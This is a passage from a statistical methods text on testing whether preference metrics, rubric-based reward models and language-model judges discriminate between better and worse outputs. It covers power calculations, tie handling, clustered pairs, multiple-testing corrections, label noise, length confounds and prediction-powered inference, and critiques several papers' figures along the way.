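| One general rubric, written by people | 48.8% | 0.192 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 scores each report without a rubric | 60.3% | 0.315 | 62.4% |
| GPT-5 compares the two reports directly | 59.9% | none | none |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% | 0.328 | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes the rubrics, no extra training | 58.5% | 0.314 | 62.3% |
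| The same model, trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 0.317 | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded by a judge's opinion of the rubric | 61.5% | 0.296 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for matching human preferences | 64.8% | 0.384 | 65.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, both rewards | 65.7% | 0.376 | 64.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5 on all three methods it was tested with. The smaller Qwen3-14B followed much the same pattern as Qwen3-30B-A3B, rising from 56.1% and 0.246 without training to 65.2% and 0.366 with both rewards.

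In most rows, the accuracy is within 4 percentage points of the prediction, but the general rubric's is almost 9 points below. The researchers call its accuracy near-random, but a d_z of 0.192 on 574 pairs gives a t of 4.6, so its mean difference is clearly above zero. Ties may explain the conflict, because the accuracy formula counts them as failures. If about 18% of the pairs tied, counting each tie as half a win would bring the accuracy up to the prediction. Some unusually large wins could also explain the gap. The paper gives no tie counts, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

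Accuracy and d_z also rank some of the training methods differently. Rewarding the rubric writer with a judge's opinion gave higher accuracy but a lower d_z than imitating GPT-5. Using both rewards instead of the preference reward alone got five more of the 574 pairs right but slightly lowered d_z. Differences that small don't establish which method is better. The researchers interpret the rise in d_z from reinforcement learning as a growing margin between accepted and rejected reports, but d_z also rises when the margins become more consistent. They would need to report the mean differences to show that the margins grew.

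The paper treats the 71.4% agreement between pairs of experts as a practical upper limit on accuracy. A good metric can exceed it because the label is a majority vote, which a metric can match more often than two experts match each other.

The researchers then used the rubrics as rewards to train a system that writes research reports. On a benchmark of 100 research questions, its overall score was 41.8 without this training, 42.9 with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with rubrics from the model trained on both rewards. The three kinds of rubric rank in the same order here as they do on accuracy and d_z, but the sizes of the gains don't match. GPT-5's rubrics were 12 percentage points more accurate than the general rubric, but the benchmark score was only 0.5 higher with them. The trained model's rubrics were another 5 points more accurate, and the score was 5.9 higher.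 The paper gives one score for each version, so random variation between training runs could explain some of the mismatch.

### Paired accuracy and pooled AUC

The DeepResearch paper describes preference accuracy as equivalent to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is normally pooled across prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen preferred output scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected output from any prompt, with half credit for ties.

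In the invented data, pairing each of the 12 preferred outputs with each of the 12 rejected ones gives 144 comparisons. The preferred output wins 89, loses 49 and ties 6, so the pooled AUC, with half credit for ties, is 92/144, or 64%. The half-credit win rate within pairs is 79%. Only 12 of the 144 comparisons are within a prompt. In the other 132, the preferred output for a hard prompt often scores below the rejected one for an easy prompt.

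The paper's statement holds only if the AUC is calculated within each pair, as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and then averaged. The paper's formula gives ties no credit, so the figure for the invented data would be 75%. Its results are therefore win rates that count ties as failures, and they aren't comparable with a pooled AUC from another paper.

Pooled AUC also changes when a metric scores some prompts higher overall, even if every paired difference stays the same. Subtracting each prompt's average score from both of its outputs' scores would raise the pooled AUC of the invented data from 64% to 89% without changing the wins, losses or d_z. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, confirmed on 378 prompts that shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount never changes their order.

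The paired figure is the right one for choosing between answers to the same prompt. The pooled figure is better for selecting the highest-scoring answers from a mixed collection, for example to build a training set. The invented metric is much weaker for that purpose than its 79% suggests.

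## How many pairs are needed

The number of pairs an experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the effect the experimenter wants to detect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at a two-sided cut-off of 0.05. For the paired t-test, the number is then about

n ≈ 7.85 / d_z² + 1.9

rounded up to a whole pair. Here d_z is the true value, not an estimate from a sample.

### The parts of the formula

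StatProofBook's *Power analysis, minimum detectable effect and minimum required sample size* derives the first part from the normal approximation. In a large sample, a result in the metric's favour is significant if the observed mean is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The observed mean has an 80% chance of falling above the point 0.84 standard errors below the true mean. For 80% power, the true mean must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero. The true mean is d_z × √n standard errors above zero, so n is 2.80²/d_z², or 7.85/d_z² before rounding.

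The extra 1.9 pairs, half the square of 1.96, are needed because the t-test has to estimate the standard deviation. Tang (2018), in *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions*, credits this correction to a 1981 paper by Guenther and notes that it still tends to give slightly too few pairs. Tang's further correction adds less than half a pair once the sample reaches ten.

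The formula gives 199 pairs for a d_z of 0.2, 34 for 0.5 and 15 for 0.8. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/power/pairt* gets the same 199 from R's built-in power command. Halving d_z roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

A less noisy metric needs fewer pairs. In the earlier example of a noisy judge, averaging ten scores per output raised d_z from 0.36 to 0.60, which reduces the requirement from 63 pairs to 24. The extra scoring may be cheaper than paying people to label another 39 pairs.

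For 90% power, 7.85 becomes 10.5. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculated that 90% power required about 119 paired observations to detect a d of 0.30 and about 114 to detect a 65% win rate. It then used 620 questions in one setting and 200 scenarios in the other.

### The Wilcoxon and sign tests

For normally distributed differences, dividing the t-test's requirement by the Wilcoxon test's relative efficiency of 0.955 gives a good estimate for the Wilcoxon test. The sign test, whose relative efficiency is only 0.637, has its own formula, where p is the true win rate among decided pairs:

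n ≈ ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a 70% win rate, this gives 47 decided pairs. If the paired differences are normally distributed, that win rate corresponds to a d_z of 0.52, and the t-test needs 31 pairs.

*Approximate number of pairs for 80% power with normally distributed differences*

| True d_z | Win rate | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 199 | 209 | 310 |
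| 0.3 | 62% | 90 | 95 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 34 | 36 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 15 | 16 | 22 |

The sign test's figures are rough because its p-values change in steps. For a 70% win rate, the exact test has 78% power with 47 decided pairs, 75% with 48 and 81% with 49.

The number of pairs required for the sign test also excludes ties. Hoover points out in *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure* that standard software and textbooks leave ties out of sample-size calculations for this test. A simple adjustment is to divide the required number of decided (untied) pairs by the share of pairs expected to be decided. If 10% of pairs tie, getting 47 decided pairs takes about 53 pairs in total. At the medical experiment's 62% tie rate, it takes about 123.

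### What twelve pairs can detect

Solving the formula for d_z gives the smallest effect that an experiment can detect with 80% power. For twelve pairs it is about 0.9, which corresponds to a win rate of 81% if the differences are normally distributed. If the true d_z were 0.60, the value estimated from the invented data, the t-test would reach significance in slightly less than half of experiments with twelve pairs. Achieving 80% power would require 24 pairs.

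Some papers give much higher power estimates. *ELLS–NSBA three-stage framework for optimal DG/SC placement and EV integration*, which compares algorithms for planning electricity networks, uses ten runs per algorithm. It states that this gives the Wilcoxon test at least 80% power for a d of 0.6 and 100% for a d of 0.8. If that d is d_z and the differences are normal, even the t-test has only about 40% power at 0.6 and 62% at 0.8.

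When power is low, significant results also tend to overestimate the effect. With twelve pairs, the t-test is significant only if t is at least 2.201 in either direction, which corresponds to an observed d_z of at least 0.64 (2.201/√12). If the true d_z is 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore more than twice the true value. These estimates average about 0.86, nearly three times the true value. Only about 16% of such experiments produce a significant result. With 90 pairs, which give 80% power for a d_z of 0.3, the significant estimates average about 0.34.

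The small-sample correction for d lowers every estimate from twelve pairs by 7%, but it does not remove the exaggeration that comes from selecting the significant estimates. A reader who sees a d_z of 0.9 from a dozen pairs should expect a smaller value in a larger experiment, especially if the researchers tried several metrics and reported only the one that reached significance.

### Results that are not significant

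A metric with a true d_z of 0.5 is useful for many purposes, but the t-test would miss it in about 65% of experiments with twelve pairs. A non-significant result from so few pairs is therefore weak evidence that the metric fails.

The confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. With six wins and six losses, the Wilson interval for the win rate runs from 25% to 75%, so the metric could still be fairly good at picking the better output or fairly consistent in picking the worse one. With 50 wins and 50 losses, the interval runs from 40% to 60%, which rules out a high win rate.

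An equivalence test formally checks whether an effect is negligible. The experimenter first chooses bounds, such as −3 and 3 points, between which a mean difference would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true mean difference lies outside these bounds, which reverses the usual roles of the hypotheses (SAS, *The POWER Procedure*). The experimenter then runs a one-sided test against each bound and can claim equivalence only if both tests are significant. With a cut-off of 0.05 for each test, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

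For the invented data, the 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 12.8 points, so the data do not support equivalence. If 100 pairs had a mean difference of 0.5 points and the same standard deviation of 11.5, the interval would run from −1.4 to 2.4, and the experimenter could claim that the mean margin is negligible. A metric with many narrow wins and a few large losses could also pass this test, so a claim that the metric cannot rank outputs also needs a narrow interval for the win rate.

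Showing that an effect is negligible takes many pairs. RDocumentation describes an R function for planning paired equivalence tests, with bounds in points or in d_z. By the usual normal approximation, 80% power takes about 35 pairs for bounds of ±0.5 in d_z and about 215 for ±0.2, even if the true effect is exactly zero. With twelve pairs, the bounds would have to be about ±0.9, and a metric with a d_z just below 0.9 is quite useful. The experimenter also has to choose the bounds before seeing the scores, because wide enough bounds make any result look equivalent.

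### A study of human preference judgments

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, January 2026) applied the same reasoning to people's choices between language models. Each judgment is a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie, so the calculation is the same as for a sign test. The main data came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated questions.

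Lee studied 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 judgments that weren't ties, and 15 pairs on MT-Bench. For each pair, Lee dropped the ties and calculated each model's share of the remaining judgments. Lee then calculated how many judgments a test would need to detect each gap with 90% power, which is 2.63/(p − 0.5)² for a win rate p. Lee also drew repeated samples from the real judgments to see how often a test detected the difference at each sample size.

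*Judgments needed for 90% power, ties excluded*

| Model pairs, from closest to most unequal | Chatbot Arena: win rate | Judgments | MT-Bench: win rate | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 58% | 395 | 55% | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 69% | 73 | 69% | 75 |
| Median | 82% | 26 | 79% | 32 |

A typical pair of models needs only a few dozen judgments, but close comparisons need hundreds or thousands. Six of the 34 Arena pairs had win rates within 10 percentage points of 50%, and these six needed a median of about 500 judgments. Lee notes that comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so the estimate of a few dozen may be too low for a typical pair.

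Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, because preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. The table gives little support for this, because although the MT-Bench gaps are slightly smaller at all three percentiles, the estimates come from too few pairs of models to rank the two sources. A separate comparison with equal numbers of judgments from each source favoured MT-Bench.

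The same difficulty appeared outside chat. In a set of human choices between generated images, 14.2% of comparisons were within 10 percentage points of an even split, as were 41% of the model pairs on a site for comparing code. These figures are rough because some comparisons had as few as ten judgments. With ten judgments, two equally good models would appear more than 10 points from even about a third of the time.

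Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate how many the full experiment requires. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies that about 731 are needed. But the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 69%. If the true win rate were 69%, about 75 judgments would be needed, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter and use the pilot to estimate the tie rate and the spread of the scores.

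The median tie rate on Chatbot Arena was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among the close comparisons, which already needed the most judgments. Lee recalculated the gaps by dropping ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each model, or counting ties against the first model.

*Effect of ties on the 10th-percentile gap*

| Treatment of ties | Gap from 50%, in percentage points | Judgments printed by Lee | Judgments from Lee's formula |
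|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 | 186 | 149 |
| Half a vote each | 10.5 | 300 | 238 |
| Against the first model | 9.3 | 385 | 304 |

The printed numbers do not match Lee's own formula, but both columns show the requirement rising by about 60% with half votes and roughly doubling when ties count against one model. (The gap of 13.3 points also differs from the 8.2 points in the main results for the same percentile, which the paper does not explain.)

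The recalculated figure of 238 judgments for half votes is still too high. The formula assumes that every judgment scores 0 or 1, but a tie scores 0.5, which makes the scores less variable as well as narrowing the gap. The fall in the gap from 13.3 to 10.5 points implies that about 21% of judgments were ties, so the experimenter would have to collect about 189 judgments to get 149 decided ones. Counting ties against one model is a poor basis for planning because it has the same flaw as counting them as failures and testing against 50%.

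### A minimum of fifteen

Arawjo describes his software's 15-item minimum as loosely based on his simulations, where controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at 15 items. The same minimum applies to the human labels used to correct a biased language-model judge, because earlier research found that this correction can perform badly with very few labels.

The rule keeps users from relying on intervals that are too narrow or approximations that they can't check on so few values, and from reporting the most exaggerated estimates. But fifteen items are not necessarily enough. In one demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts on a classification task, using random sets of 20 items from a pool of 120. The prompt with the highest score was a suboptimal choice 43% of the time. After correction for the 28 comparisons between prompts, the software ruled out the worst prompt in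 only 3% of the 20-item sets, compared with 97% of the 80-item sets.

Exact tests remain valid below fifteen pairs, but they need at least six decided pairs to reach two-sided significance. With twelve decided pairs, the sign test has 89% power to detect a 90% win rate but only 25% power to detect a 70% win rate. A small experiment can therefore confirm that a metric scores obviously bad answers lower, but if the result is not significant, it is still quite possible that the metric is moderately good.

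Following Arawjo's rule would mean leaving out the exact Wilcoxon p-value for the twelve invented pairs, even though it is valid evidence of discrimination. The rule is more useful for the effect size, because so few pairs give a poor estimate of it.

### Adding pairs until the result is significant

Labeling more pairs after a t-test gives a p-value of 0.063 adds useful data. But if the experimenter keeps adding pairs and retesting until p falls below 0.05, a useless metric gets extra chances to pass by luck.

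Repeated testing raises the false positive rate, which can be calculated exactly for the sign test. Suppose a metric has no discrimination and never ties, and the experimenter tests after every pair from the 6th to the 20th, stopping at the first p-value of 0.05 or less. A single test on 20 pairs would give a false positive 4.1% of the time. Repeated testing raises the rate to 7.1% by the 12th pair and 10.7% by the 20th. With no limit on the number of pairs, the experimenter would eventually get a false positive.

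Even one optional observation raises the false-positive rate. Mattner (2007), in *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent*, proved that the formula in the title is approximately right in large samples for common one-sided tests, including the t-test. With 100 observations, a false-positive rate of 5% rises to about 5.5%. With twelve, a more precise version of the formula gives about 6.2%, though this is only a rough guide for such a small sample. Mattner found that textbooks rarely discuss the problem, although William Feller had raised it in 1940 when criticising experiments on extrasensory perception.

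The simplest remedy is to treat the first twelve pairs as a pilot and test only new ones. A group-sequential design uses all the data, but the experimenter must fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter cut-off for each. In a design Stuart Pocock published in 1977, an experimenter who plans to test halfway through and again at the end uses a cut-off of 0.0294 both times, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. For example, the experimenter could test after 20 pairs, stop if p is below 0.0294, and otherwise collect 20 more and test all 40.

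Some designs let the experimenter enlarge the sample after an interim look. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* explains that this need not increase false positives if the conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far, is high enough. In one example, with 110 observations planned and an interim look after 55, the conditional power had to be at least 43%. That calculation assumes a known variance, so it does not suit an experiment with a dozen pairs.

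An experimenter who wants to check after every pair can use an e-value, a measure of evidence designed for continuous monitoring. For w wins in m decided pairs, one version is

E = 2^m / ((m + 1) × C(m, w))

where C(m, w) is the number of ways to arrange the wins. If the metric does not discriminate, the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the experiment runs. The 9 wins and 2 losses in the invented data give an E of only 3.1. After 20 decided pairs, E reaches 20 with 17 wins, whereas a single sign test planned for 20 pairs needs only 15.

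## Errors the tests do not detect

Adding pairs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct mistakes in how the experimenter built or labelled the pairs. Such mistakes can make a useless metric look good or hide a good one, and the p-value doesn't reveal either problem.

### Several pairs from one prompt

Suppose an experimenter takes one good answer to each of twelve prompts and damages it in five different ways. That makes sixty pairs, but the five pairs for each prompt share the same preferred answer. If the metric scores that answer too high, all five paired differences are too large.

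The correlation ρ between two differences from the same prompt measures this dependence. With m pairs per prompt, dependence multiplies the variance of the mean difference by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each difference has variance σ² and any two differences from the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m differences from one prompt is the sum of m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ², which equals mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the differences were independent, it would be only mσ².

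A ρ of 0.5 is realistic here. Suppose the six scores for a prompt vary independently with variance s², apart from the shared effect of the prompt's difficulty. Each difference then has variance 2s². Two differences from the same prompt share only the preferred answer's score, so their covariance is s² and their correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the sixty pairs provide about as much information as twenty independent pairs. An analyst who treats all sixty as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.7, and about a quarter of useless metrics will pass a test at the 0.05 level.

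Miller measured the problem on real evaluations. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 1.88 times as large once he allowed for the grouping, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions were as informative as about 700 independent ones. The ratio of standard errors was 3.05 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for one model's scores. Paired differences may be less correlated, because a prompt's difficulty cancels out.

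The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each prompt and test the twelve averages. This loses no precision in the example. Each average has 0.6 times the variance of a single difference, so twelve averages are as precise as twenty independent pairs. But averaging raises d_z, by a factor of 1.29 here, so authors should state whether their d_z describes single pairs or prompt averages.

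The exact Wilcoxon test assumes that differences are distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis, which may not hold when pairs share a preferred answer. The preferred answer's score minus the average of the five others can have a skewed distribution even if the metric does not discriminate. A permutation test avoids the symmetry assumption by treating each of the six answers as equally likely to have been the preferred one.

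Miller gives a formula for the standard error of grouped paired differences that also works when groups differ in size. For each group, the formula totals the deviations from the overall mean. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, divided by the number of pairs. The formula suits large evaluations better than small ones. With twelve equal groups and Miller's multiplier of 1.96, the interval is about 15% narrower than the t interval calculated from the group averages.

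Another remedy is to resample whole groups. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots act on needs that a user implies but does not state. A language model graded each reply as pass, partial or fail, and 17 people checked its grading by rating a sample of 60 replies, for a total of 258 ratings. Because ratings of the same reply are related, the researchers drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of replies and kept all the ratings of each reply together. Agreement between the people and the model was 0.50 (interval 0.40 to 0.60), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

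For the benchmark's main results, Harfi and colleagues instead resampled 624 graded replies one at a time. Those replies came from 198 conversations built from only 25 scenarios. With about 25 replies per scenario, even a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 3.4, making the 624 replies equivalent to about 180 independent ones. Their intervals are probably too narrow for estimating performance on new scenarios.

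Resampling groups works only if there are many groups. With twelve prompts, the bootstrap has the same weakness as with twelve single pairs, so averaging is safer.

### Four participants or thousands of comparisons

The choice of unit of analysis can decide whether a result is significant. Text embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can measure their similarity. Standard embeddings place "it should be legal" close to "it should be illegal" because the wording is similar. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tuned an embedding model to place a person's opinion closer to statements that the person agrees with.

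Each test triplet contains a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated more favourably and one they rated less favourably. A model gets a triplet right if it places the participant's text closer to the favoured statement. The original and tuned models scored the same triplets, so each participant's paired difference is the tuned model's accuracy on their triplets minus the original's.

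Accuracy rose by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 442 participants in eleven data sets (Wilcoxon p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁹). The tests gave conflicting results for four small groups from Polis, a platform where people write comments and vote on them.

*Tuned against original embedding in four small groups*

| Topic | Participants | Gain (points) | Wilcoxon p, by participant | Smallest possible Wilcoxon p | McNemar p, by triplet |
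|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle minimum wage | 4 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Brexit | 4 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Universal basic income | 5 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| Canadian electoral reform | 6 | 6.3 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Blair and colleagues attribute the non-significant Wilcoxon results to low power. They point out that accuracy rose in all four groups and that the triplet-level tests were all significant.

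The Wilcoxon test had little power. In three of the groups, it could not have reached 0.05 even if every participant's accuracy had risen. The triplet-level results are also weak evidence of a real gain, because McNemar's test assumes that triplets are independent, and these are not. All of a participant's triplets contain the same text by that participant, and many share statements. Someone who agrees with 20 statements and disagrees with 20 others produces 400 triplets from only 40 votes. If tuning moves one agreed statement closer to the participant's text, it can change the results of 20 triplets at once.

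A small amount of dependence would make most of these results non-significant. The Seattle result would lose significance at a design effect of 1.1, the basic income result at 1.6 and the Brexit result at 2.0. Over all eleven data sets, the two models disagreed on an average of 56 triplets per participant, and with that many triplets a ρ of 0.02 gives a design effect of 2.1. Only the Canadian result would still be significant, because it would lose significance only at a design effect of about 10.

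The four groups alone therefore provide little evidence about whether tuning helps new participants. The rise in average accuracy in all eleven data sets is better evidence of a gain. Its two-sided probability would be 2 in 2,048 if each rise or fall were an independent coin toss. The researchers could also have pooled the 19 participants from the small groups, enough for a Wilcoxon test to reach significance.

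### Testing several metrics

An experimenter who tests ten useless metrics at the 0.05 level has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false positive if the results are independent. Metrics that score the same pairs usually give correlated results, which lowers the chance, but it can still be far above 5%.

Sture Holm published a correction for testing several metrics at once in 1979. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With k metrics, the smallest must be at or below 0.05/k to count as significant, the next at or below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the analyst stops and treats that one and all larger ones as non-significant.

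*Holm's correction for five metrics (invented p-values)*

| Metric | p-value | Cut-off | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | yes |
| B | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| C | 0.019 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | no |
| D | 0.030 | none, already stopped | no |
| E | 0.240 | none, already stopped | no |

Without the correction, four metrics would pass. Metric C has the same p-value as the Wilcoxon test on the twelve invented pairs, so that result would not have passed the correction if the experimenter had also tested these four other metrics. The list has to include every metric the experimenter tested, not just those in the paper.

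The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose three of the five metrics are useless. When the procedure reaches the first useless one, at least three metrics remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/3. Each of the three has at most a 0.05/3 chance of a p-value that low, and these chances add up to at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, as when the metrics score the same pairs.

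With few pairs, an exact test may be unable to give a p-value low enough for the stricter cut-offs that apply when there are several metrics. Six wins out of six give a p-value of 0.031, which with two metrics passes only if the other metric's p-value is 0.025 or less. With ten metrics, the smallest p-value must be 0.005 or less, which requires at least nine decided pairs.

### Comparing two metrics directly

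Suppose metric A wins 27 of 40 pairs and metric B wins 26 of the same 40, with no ties. The sign test gives p-values of 0.038 and 0.081, so only A's result is significant, although A won only one more pair. A comparison of the two metrics depends on the pairs where only one of them was right. If A alone was right on seven pairs and B alone on six, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.

Two metrics can each be significant and still differ significantly from each other. Suppose metric A wins 36 pairs and metric B wins 27, and both results are clearly significant. If A alone was right on eleven pairs and B alone on two, comparing them directly gives a p-value of 0.022 in favour of A. If the metrics share a scale, the analyst can also subtract B's paired difference from A's for each pair and run a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test on the results.

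*ProactBench* makes a similar comparison. Harfi and colleagues correlated 16 models' results on six standard benchmarks and three parts of their own benchmark, and applied Holm's correction to all 36 correlations. One part, Recovery, tests whether a chatbot offers something useful after the user says the task is finished. None of its correlations with the standard benchmarks was significant. That does not prove they are weaker than the others, because with 16 models a correlation of 0.51, Recovery's average, is barely significant even before correction (p ≈ 0.04). The researchers' direct estimate of the gap is much better evidence that Recovery is different. The standard benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.83 with one another, and the 95% interval for the difference between that and Recovery's average ran from 0.08 to 0.57.

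### Wrong preference labels

Suppose a metric truly wins 80% of pairs, but a random 25% of the labels are the wrong way round. A wrong label turns a win into a loss and a loss into a win. The metric appears to win 80% of the correctly labelled pairs and 20% of the others:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

If a share f of the labels is wrong, the win rate's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2f. Here that factor is 0.5, so the 30-point advantage becomes 15 points.

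The effect on d_z is larger. A wrong label changes a paired difference from D to −D, so the mean difference μ becomes (1 − 2f)μ. But D² stays the same, and so does its average, μ² + σ². The variance is that average minus the square of the new mean, so it rises as the mean falls. Dividing the new mean by the new standard deviation gives

observed d_z = (1 − 2f)d_z / √(1 + d_z² × (1 − (1 − 2f)²))

If the differences are normally distributed, an 80% win rate corresponds to a d_z of 0.84. With f = 0.25, the numerator is 0.42 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.706 × 0.75) = 1.24, so the observed d_z is 0.34. To reach 80% power, the t-test would then need about 70 pairs instead of 14.

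Random label errors make a good metric look mediocre, but they do not create false positives, because randomly flipping labels makes no difference to a metric that cannot discriminate. If the experimenter knows the fraction f of labels that are flipped, dividing the win rate's observed advantage over 50% by 1 − 2f recovers the true advantage, but it also widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f).

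Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of f, the probability that a rater judges a pair wrongly. If each pair has a right answer and raters make independent errors, two raters agree with probability (1 − f)² + f². In the DeepResearch rubric study, pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which implies that a single expert is wrong about 17% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts would be wrong about 8% of the time, so using more raters can improve an experiment even with the same number of pairs.

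Systematic rating errors can make a bad metric look better. If tired raters choose the longer answer and the metric also favours length, those pairs count as wins for the metric even when the longer answer is not better.

### Length and other shortcuts

Response length can predict preferences even when the labels are right. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (September 2026), Yuan, Lin and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted which response people preferred in 5,000 comparisons from each of three public data sets. They used an AUC that compares the two responses within each pair, where 0.5 is chance.

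*Length as a predictor of human preference*

| Data set | AUC of length alone | Comparisons of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chatbot replies | 0.61 | 810 |
| WebGPT, model-written answers | 0.59 | 370 |
| SHP, answers by Reddit users | 0.67 | 400 |

On 5,000 comparisons, a metric that only counted words would get a p-value close to zero. The significance test would be correct, because word count is related to the labels, but it would not show that the metric measures anything else about quality.

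Yuan and colleagues tested whether people prefer responses that sound more human. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written answers and scored each response by how much more probable it was under that model than under the original. They made three versions of this score from different training data. All three almost always ranked a human-written response above a model-written one. Length can't explain this, because the model-written responses were usually longer.

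The scores were only weakly related to preference. The researchers then kept only the comparisons whose two responses were in the same 10-word length range. On these, agreement with human preference either fell to chance or reversed, meaning that the preferred response tended to have the lower score. To allow for repeated questions, they calculated intervals by resampling whole questions or posts. This mattered most for SHP, where the 5,000 comparisons came from only 1,430 posts.

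The matched comparisons make up only 7% to 16% of the originals. With 370 of them, the margin of error around 50% is about 5 percentage points, so a slight preference for human-sounding responses could go undetected. The matched comparisons may also be unusual, since people might find it harder to choose between two answers of equal length. Matching on length can also remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer may be better if it contains more information.

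At these rates, matching after the fact would shrink a small experiment of twelve pairs to one or two. It is better to construct the pairs so that the preferred output is longer in half of them. A metric that rewards only length would then win half the pairs. If the pairs already exist, the experimenter can report the win rate separately for those in which the preferred output is shorter. The same approach works for formatting, confident wording or any other feature that a metric might reward in place of quality.

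### Using a judge in place of people

In a preference experiment, a language-model judge can be the metric under test or the source of the labels. If it is the metric and people supply the labels, the usual tests apply without correction, because any bias in the judge is part of what the experiment measures. If the judge supplies the labels, the experiment shows only whether the metric agrees with the judge. When both favor long answers, for example, the metric would do well even if people disagreed with their choices.

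Researchers often justify the second use by showing that the judge agrees with people on a small sample. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which people's scores had no true difference between conditions, and tests on the judge's scores often found one. For 1-to-5 ratings, under several common measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The risk returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in some simulations with a strongly biased judge, the false-positive rate was still about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

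A likely reason is that a judge with little random noise agrees closely with people but also makes a small, consistent bias easy to detect. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to every answer from one of two equally good systems. On a 5-point scale, that hardly affects agreement. But if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, 500 pairs give a t of about 4.5, which falsely indicates that one system is better. Judging more pairs tends to increase t further.

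Arawjo found a real case in 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters gave the topics nearly equal average scores (p = 0.47). The same comparison using scores from a panel of six language models gave p = 0.0002, although the panel agreed fairly well with the raters (0.66). The panel overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge labels with a few human ones. For example, the judge might label 1,050 pairs, and people might label 50 of those, chosen at random.

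*Prediction-powered estimate of a metric's win rate (invented data)*

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate by the judge's labels, other 1,000 pairs | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Win rate by the judge's labels, 50 shared pairs | 35 / 50 | 70% |
| Win rate by human labels, same 50 pairs | 31 / 50 | 62% |
| Correction | 62% − 70% | −8 points |
| Corrected win rate | 72% − 8 points | 64% |

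The correction is estimated from only 50 pairs, so the interval has to include its uncertainty. If the judge labelled six losses as wins and two wins as losses in those pairs, the correction has a standard error of 5.6 points, and the judge's 72% has one of 1.4 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 5.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 53% to 75%. The interval would be 49% to 75% from the 50 human labels alone and 69% to 75% from the judge's 1,000 labels alone, which excludes the corrected estimate of 64%.

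The estimate can be refined by giving the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. The best weight here is about 0.66, which gives a win rate of 63% with an interval from 53% to 74%, as precise as an estimate from about 85 human labels.

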